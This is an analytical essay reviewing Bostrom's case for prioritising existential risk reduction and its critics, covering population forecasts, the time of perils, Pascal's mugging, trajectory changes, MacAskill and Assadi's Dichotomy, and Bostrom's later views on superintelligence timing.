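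Even under a constant risk, however, some versions of the future contain a very large number of expected lives. Thorstad also considers an estimate that the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century. If humanity fills it after a thousand years and faces a 20 per cent risk each century throughout, it has only an 11 per cent chance of getting that far and would not last long afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would still save about 50 billion expected lives. But such a population is hard to believe in, since it would be a billion times what the Earth could support on the same estimate.

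### How many people there will be

Bostrom bases his estimates of future lives on the number of people a place could support. Thorstad objects that human populations do not simply grow to fill the space available. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and about 2.3 by 2022. In most rich countries, fertility has for decades been too low to keep the population stable without immigration. When Thorstad wrote his paper, demographers expected world population to stop growing by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then decline.

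Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would then save at most 300 lives.

Some people expect groups with large families to reverse the decline as they become a larger share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often do not share their parents' enthusiasm for large families. His forecast is reasonable for the next few centuries, but sixty years of falling birth rates are weak evidence about the next million years. A population that dwindled to nothing would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so the projection may describe another existential risk. Thorstad himself suggests that enlarging the future population could matter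 more than preventing disasters. He also notes that digital minds designed to value expansion might be much more likely than humans to fill the available space, so the demographic objection has little bearing on Bostrom's third count.

### The time of perils

Most of Thorstad's reductions depend on existential risk staying high, but many people who worry about it expect it to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Bostrom takes a similar view when he writes that a civilisation that reached technological maturity without ruining its prospects would have "a good chance of realizing our astronomical axiological potential".

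Even a small chance of lasting safety after this century changes the result. Suppose you give it a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise expect a constant 20 per cent risk. If humanity survives this century, the possibility of safety adds 1 per cent of 10^16 lives, or 10^14, to the expected number of future lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth about a million lives, of which the constant-risk case accounts for only about 50. For the possibility of safety to contribute no more than those 50, its probability would have to be about 1 in 2 million or lower, and an estimate that low would be remarkably confident for a claim about the distant future.

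But safety has to be very good and come soon. Humanity would need a risk of about 1 in 10 million per century to have even a one-in-three chance of lasting a billion years. If the dangerous period went on for ten centuries, the million lives would fall to about 130,000, and after fifty centuries to about 18. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a comparison. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, has good reason to spend heavily on safety. If they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

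Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Those who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. For example, a world government would care about everyone instead of one nation's citizens. But some nations already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so unification would make existential risk at most twenty times more important than it is to their governments. Thorstad thinks the danger would pass so quickly only with a much larger change.

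Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people become richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well will eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. He adds that safety research can be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids could also direct one towards the Earth, and that countries may spend too little on safety because it is a global public good.

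Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, because he says the issues are too difficult to settle within the paper. This is a large omission, since several of his critics rely on that possibility.

### Uncertainty about the risk itself

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad, argues that reasoning from a single constant rate of risk is a mistake. Some dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, recur for as long as people are exposed to them, while others may threaten humanity only during a transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, it may not face that danger again, and if such AI is impossible, it never posed a danger.

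Uncertainty about the size of a recurring risk also raises the estimated chance of long survival. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1 per cent a year was at least ten times too high. Suppose you find 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent equally credible. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then the average of its chances under the two rates, which is 18 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. Averaging the rates themselves would wrongly give 0.4 per cent. Over longer periods, the lowest rates you consider possible come to account for most of the estimated chance of survival.

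The forum post puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. A commenter asked why it should not be 0.5 or 50 per cent, and the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement. On Bostrom's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, even a probability of 0.5 per cent would make a 10^-8 reduction in existential risk worth half a million lives.

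In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) allows a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10^52 lives. One commenter accepted that this might work but pointed out that supporters now have to claim that one dangerous technology, used well, could eliminate the danger from all the others. People who do not believe in superintelligence have little reason to agree.

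### Predicting effects over long spans

A large expected future does not establish that money spent protecting it does more good than money spent on health. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health work in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to raise slightly the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

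Tarsney estimates the second effect very cautiously. He reasons that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could surely raise its chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

Tarsney then allows for the effect to fade. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the rescue still matters after t years is e^(−rt). He also assumes that the value at stake grows as settlers spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, reaching a number of stars that increases roughly with the cube of time. He multiplies the value in each future year by the chance that the rescue still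 matters, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by 2 × 10^-14.

On these assumptions, the spending on survival does more good if r is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the threshold falls to about 1.2 in a million per century. Thorstad then assumes slower settlement, with each colony maturing for a thousand years before it sends people to the next star. This lowers the threshold for a spacefaring humanity to about 0.15 per cent per century.

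The price of reducing risk matters as much as the size of the future. At Tarsney's rate, reducing the risk by 10^-8 costs about $500 billion. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of lasting safety, that reduction saves a million expected lives at $500,000 each, while the best health charities can save a life for roughly $3,000. But Tarsney also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. At that rate, the same million lives would cost ten cents each. Bostrom gives no price for any of his reductions, so he shows that they would be valuable but not that anyone can afford them.

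The case for spending on survival becomes much stronger when Tarsney allows for uncertainty. He assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to interstellar settlement and a further 1 in 1,000 chance to r being no higher than one in a million per year. These assumptions alone make the spending 47 times as good as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers fill space with digital minds makes it more than 100 billion times as good. Tarsney concludes that the case looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

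### Tiny probabilities of vast value

In a note, Bostrom acknowledges that theories which add up value face unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, and he sets these aside. He had already written about the problem of small chances in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a short dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but he maximises expected value, and however small a probability he names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

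In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of treating such small chances, including ignoring them, has unwelcome consequences. They imagine someone with one more year to live who receives a series of offers. Each offer makes the promised life ten times longer but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has exchanged a certain year for a chance of about 2 in 10^22 of a vastly longer life, and will almost certainly die that night.

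In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who accepts every trade and approves of the result is reckless, and will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough reward. Someone who stops at some point is timid, and turns down a vastly greater reward to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other choice is to approve of each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

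Familiar remedies for Pascal's problem are forms of timidity. Someone who caps value will care less about saving a given group of people if enough good exists elsewhere, even in a distant galaxy. Someone who treats probabilities below some threshold as zero may refuse to contribute a little to a project that would clearly be worthwhile if a million people contributed. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the reckless conclusion and adds that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of survival infinite. A commenter replied that every other action then has infinite expected value too, since each leaves some chance of an infinite reward, so the calculation can no longer rank them.

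Bostrom's argument does not always need such small chances. If a government programme cut this century's risk by one percentage point, and there were then a 10 per cent chance of lasting safety, the programme would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing the long future. People routinely insure themselves against less likely events. But in his closing comparison, Bostrom multiplies a reduction of 10^-20 by a 1 per cent chance that the estimate is correct. The result, 1 in 10^22, is even smaller than the chance left after 50,000 of Beckstead and Thomas's trades. A timid reader can support the government programme and still reject that comparison.

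## Whether preventing existential catastrophe should come first

Reducing existential risk could do enormous good and still not deserve top priority if other work would do more. Bostrom argued that it should be the top priority for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind. A small but well-funded research field has since grown up around his ideas.

### The paper's influence

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations on Google Scholar on 10 May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different way of thinking about existential risk had 24. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists about forty works that cite the 2013 paper, on subjects as varied as climate change, space tourism and co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists. Many authors probably cite it only for its definition of existential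 risk, so these counts are weak evidence that they accept the priority claim.

Ord's *The Precipice* draws more clearly on Bostrom. Ord shortened Bostrom's definition of an existential risk to one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he treated preventing such risks as a less absolute priority. He thinks it is worth spending something on large catastrophes that humanity would survive, because they could make an existential one more likely. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also credits Bostrom's 2013 paper and work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead with the idea of picturing civilisation's history as a path through a space whose dimensions include technology, coordination and wisdom.

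In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended the broader thesis that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Someone can accept this without thinking that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve that future, and MacAskill now rejects the inference from the first claim to the second.

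The link to funders is weaker. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. Not all of this concerned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's outlook appeals to such funders, and cite the writings of Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder. But Karnofsky had written on the foundation's blog that he did not find the argument of "Astronomical Waste" robust enough to play an overwhelming role in his decisions.

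Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks and that Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, referred to Ord. *Future Proof*, a report for British policymakers by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, repeated recommendations on AI from Ord's *The Precipice*. The 2013 paper's influence in each case is at best indirect.

### Support from other moral views

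The count of future lives can persuade only people who accept an additive theory of value, so Bostrom gives other arguments too. He cites Adams's idea of a shared human project and the duty to hand on what earlier generations left. He also appeals to democracy, arguing that if informed deliberation should settle public policy, then policy should favour prevention, since most people would probably support it after reflection. He argues by analogy that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong as well. Finally, he argues that even people who care only about particular individuals have a stake in the distant future if mature technology would let those individuals live for as long as their resources last.

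Another argument starts from uncertainty about morality itself. If you do not know whether an outcome would be bad but are sure it would not be good, you have a reason to prevent it. As part of his case for keeping options open, Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismal.

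These arguments give many people a reason to prevent extinction, but Cremer and Kemp object that the arguments do not show why the distant future should outweigh everything else. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites in a note, argues that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon. Both could support large budgets for preventing pandemics, but they would have little reason to regard a contented civilisation that never reached technological maturity as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

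The argument for keeping options open depends least on any particular theory of value. However, things other than an existential catastrophe can also close off options. For example, a constitution that nobody can amend does so even if life under it is fairly good.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In 2013 Beckstead objected that Bostrom's premises support a broader conclusion than the one he drew. If the future is so important because of its size, then any lasting improvement in it could be enormously valuable. That includes a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. One of Beckstead's examples of how much can depend on particular events is the US Constitution, which a different group of men could easily have written differently and which is now hard to change.

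Beckstead accepted that extinction would be far worse than slightly inferior social norms. But which problem is better to work on also depends on how much others are already doing and how much difference further effort would make. He thought small trajectory changes were hard to plan in detail, so people who wanted to bring them about might do best to improve education, science or political institutions and trust that some of the effects would last.

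Beckstead published Bostrom's emailed reply alongside his own objection. Bostrom wrote that weakening a principle makes it more certain, but that weakening it far enough leaves only "do what is best", which helps no one. He pointed out that becoming stuck in a radically worse future already counts as an existential catastrophe. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is all or nothing, and many civilisations that are good enough may eventually approach the best possible course. He allowed that values and coordination might vary by degrees in some scenarios, and added that maxipok leaves open whether direct or indirect methods reduce existential risk best.

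Bostrom had good reason to concede the point about degrees. On his smallest count of future lives, a reform that made the whole future 1 per cent better would be worth as much as 10^14 lives, the same as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He had already observed in the 2013 paper that small persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over such a long future. The dispute with Beckstead is therefore about whether people alive now can make lasting improvements of this kind.

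### The world-government case

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, test Bostrom's premise about very good and very bad futures. They begin by dividing the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P_b be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do nothing useful, and P_x the chance if you take action x. Let K_b and K_x be the expected value of the future in each case, provided that no catastrophe occurs. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action's overall impact is

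(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the benefit of making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the benefit of making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse for as long as it lasts.

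| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Founding the government makes the expected future worse by 0.04, because its existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and its trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05. Under maxipok, founding it is still the right choice, because the loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

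The result depends on the danger passing after a century. If the same 1 per cent risk returned in each of the next six centuries, humanity without a world government would have only a 94 per cent chance of surviving them all. A government that removed the risk every time would be the better choice, even if it permanently reduced the value of the future by 5 per cent. Thorstad's distinction between the risk in one century and the risk over the whole future is therefore as important here as in Bostrom's arithmetic. The example still shows that lowering existential risk can conflict with improving the expected value of the future.

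### Whether futures are all or nothing

MacAskill and Assadi then ask when such conflicts would be too small to matter. They state maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Given some modest assumptions, this would follow from a premise they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high level, and nothing we do can produce a future in between.

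One possible defence builds on Bostrom's remark about good civilisations approaching the best course. If any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value eventually achieved 90 per cent, hardly any would end up between the two. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who rules the world might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

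A more economic version of this defence is that very rich people run out of ways to spend money on themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good will eventually put most of their wealth towards it. MacAskill and Assadi object that some selfish desires have no such limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, for example, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others may sincerely pursue mistaken ideals, such as by filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

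Dichotomy might also hold if there were a limit on how good the future can be. If a hundred billion people lived freely, happily and at peace on a restored Earth, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. This suggests that such a future would already contain much of the value that any future could. But the limit would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that the world is still well short of it.

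MacAskill and Assadi think it much less plausible that badness has a limit than that goodness does. Ten times as many victims seems to make a future full of agony about ten times worse. With some 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst possible future could then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good, and even a minute chance of it would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. That conclusion would be a problem for defenders of maxipok. One reader replied that beings who could end their own lives would not go on living in agony in such numbers unless somebody deliberately kept them alive to make threats. Because that could happen, the worst futures still need attention.

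The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any ordinary use that a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may too. Nobody knows how far this evidence applies to minds unlike ours.

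Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may divide the resources between them. If people who pursue what is truly best control 30 per cent of the reachable stars, the future will have about 30 per cent of its possible value, and a slightly larger share for them would make it slightly better. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Dichotomy, since it does not depend on how well any one society develops. A reader replied that with a vast number of independent groups, the differences would average out and nobody could change the total much. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if a few large groups divide space, or if people now can influence the values of many groups at once.

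### How long other changes would last

One of Beckstead's readers argued that reforms to the English language or the New York subway would be irrelevant in five thousand years, just as changes in ancient Egypt's Old Kingdom are now. Beckstead agreed that very specific changes would probably disappear, but suggested that an early division of wealth, or a constitution that only a very large majority could amend, might last.

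MacAskill and Assadi describe how advanced AI could make such arrangements permanent. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and compare its goals with the original ones. Space settlement might have a similar effect if the distance between stars makes a settled star system easy to defend, since whoever arrives first could then keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think some lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

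Someone who doubts all this might conclude that only extinction has permanent effects, but they would then have to replace maxipok with the rule "maximise the chance that civilisation descended from humanity survives". A civilisation of machines that had killed all humans would satisfy that rule, so anyone following it would have no reason to work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), which Ord considers the highest priority.

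MacAskill and Assadi recommend widening the list of priorities to any issue on which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their candidates include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when general AI arrives.

Critics complained that MacAskill and Assadi had turned maxipok into a much stronger claim than Bostrom made. One noted that Bostrom had called it "at best" a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether it is useful rather than whether it is true. Replacing it would therefore require a rule that leads people to better decisions, not just an example in which maxipok fails. The same critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most changes that could be locked in, and that lead away from the best outcomes, would destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value. Those changes would then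 be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. Another reader doubted that the wider list would work in practice, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

The critics are right about the wording of maxipok, and Bostrom's reply to Beckstead confirms that he knew the rule had limits. But he also called existential risk reduction a "dominant consideration", and readers who took that literally needed the correction. MacAskill and Assadi do not show that lasting institutions can be improved as cheaply or as reliably as pandemic risk can be reduced. Until someone shows this, maxipok remains a reasonable way to look for good projects, though it is not a good reason to dismiss others.

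### Whose idea of a good future

MacAskill, Assadi and Bostrom all approach the future as impartial altruists. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at its Cambridge counterpart, question that starting point. They argue that the field rests on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which seeks the largest sum of wellbeing) and transhumanism (which sees value in moving beyond present human biology). Few people hold all these views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

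Their best example is permanent stagnation. They suspect most people would find it strange to put a sustainable and fair society in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war merely because its technology had stopped advancing. They overstate their case when they write that Bostrom counts anything short of fully exploiting the available matter as failure. He regards a future in which humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential as a success, though somebody still has to decide what that potential is.

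The philosopher Émile Torres had raised this difficulty in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torres argued that no fact settles what "potential" means, and that some people might measure it by happiness instead of economic output. Torres also noted that a collapse lasting a billion years would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered, because the definition requires permanent damage.

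Ord hopes to avoid the problem by first making humanity safe and deciding its ultimate aims later, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know they are safe from dystopia until they have decided what a dystopia is. They also ask who the "we" in such plans is, since most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and depends heavily on very rich donors. They recommend separating the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of the distant future, and using public deliberation to decide which risks are worth taking.

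Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they object to a few people choosing a future for everyone on the basis of contested values. Bostrom's democratic argument is open to this objection because he predicts what the public would conclude after deliberation without asking it. However, a public that considers only its own interests may neglect later generations, who cannot vote.

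### The danger to people alive now

Torres has argued in essays since 2021 that people who see immense value in the distant future could use that value to excuse terrible acts in the present. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) makes the same charge in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. If cutting the risk of extinction by even a fraction of a percentage point is such an immense moral achievement, she writes, it would justify almost any means, including steps that led to the suffering and death of millions. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate such steps, but finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their reasoning.

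Bostrom's figures permit the calculation she fears. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a policy that killed a million people but lowered existential risk by 10^-8 would save a net 99 million expected lives. Bostrom does not endorse such a policy, and he acknowledges moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. People who believe in individual rights can therefore reject it. A strict utilitarian can reject it only by arguing that such calculations are unreliable or that acting on them would do more harm in the long run.

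Bostrom makes an argument of this kind when he warns that governments could exploit speculative threats and so increase existential risk. He adds in a note that global surveillance or censorship strong enough to stop every dangerous invention would, without adequate safeguards, create serious existential risks, such as permanent totalitarian rule. This is a real restraint, but it rests mainly on the danger to humanity's future and much less on the wrong done to those who suffer.

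In another note, Bostrom suggests that as people worry more about existential risk, they might worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand, so that their fear doesn't grow without limit. This is closer to what Crary objects to. She thinks Ord and MacAskill make this kind of mistake about climate change when they ask whether warming could end humanity and so treat the deaths and displacement it already causes as less urgent. She traces the error to an abstract way of adding up wellbeing that hides unjust social structures. Her stronger claim, that questions about the value of additional lives are therefore empty, does not follow. A government that sets a budget for pandemic prevention has to give some weight to later generations, even if that weight is zero.

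### Bostrom's later course

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took up the danger of superintelligent machines, which the 2013 paper had only listed. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) summarises the scenario, in which a machine as intelligent as a human designs a better one, and so on, until the result far surpasses people and has no particular reason to share their goals.

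"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019) develops the urn of inventions from the 2013 paper. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Some people would use one, and ordinary policing could not stop them all. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crime and acting together. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at roughly the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

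Bostrom considers what might protect a world in which the hypothesis is true, including constant surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp take this as evidence of a willingness to justify measures that people would normally find unconscionable. Bostrom's proposal applies only if the hypothesis is true, which he does not claim, and he discusses the proposal's dangers. But a government that believed in the threat would face much the same choice as in MacAskill and Assadi's example, with far less reliable numbers.

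More recently, Bostrom has also worried about excessive caution. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on his 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he spent most of the conversation on existential risk but ended by saying he feared that humanity might overreact and never build general AI. That fear is consistent with his earlier view that permanent stagnation is an existential risk.

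A larger change came in 2026 with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom mostly favours moving quickly. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, although Bostrom had hinted at the position in an interview in October 2025. Much of the difference arises because the paper, subtitled "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", counts only the interests of people already alive, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves enormously.

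In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If an average person has about 40 years left, and a successful launch would extend this to 1,400, then even a 3 per cent chance of success offers 42 years in expectation, so a launch is worthwhile even with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. One reader observed that the model would equally justify deliberately killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which the reader thought most people would find abhorrent. Bostrom also considers cases in which further safety work lowers the risk, so that some delay is worthwhile. A longer delay would make sense if ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, because fewer people would die while they waited.

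The 2013 assumptions give a very different answer, because under them a fifty-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10^14 expected lives, over ten thousand times the present population. But a large share of the people alive now would die before superintelligence arrived, and one percentage point of extra safety would not compensate them. Bostrom has explained that his papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 mostly took an impersonal view, so he can hold both conclusions without contradiction. But a government deciding when to allow superintelligence would have to choose how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist.
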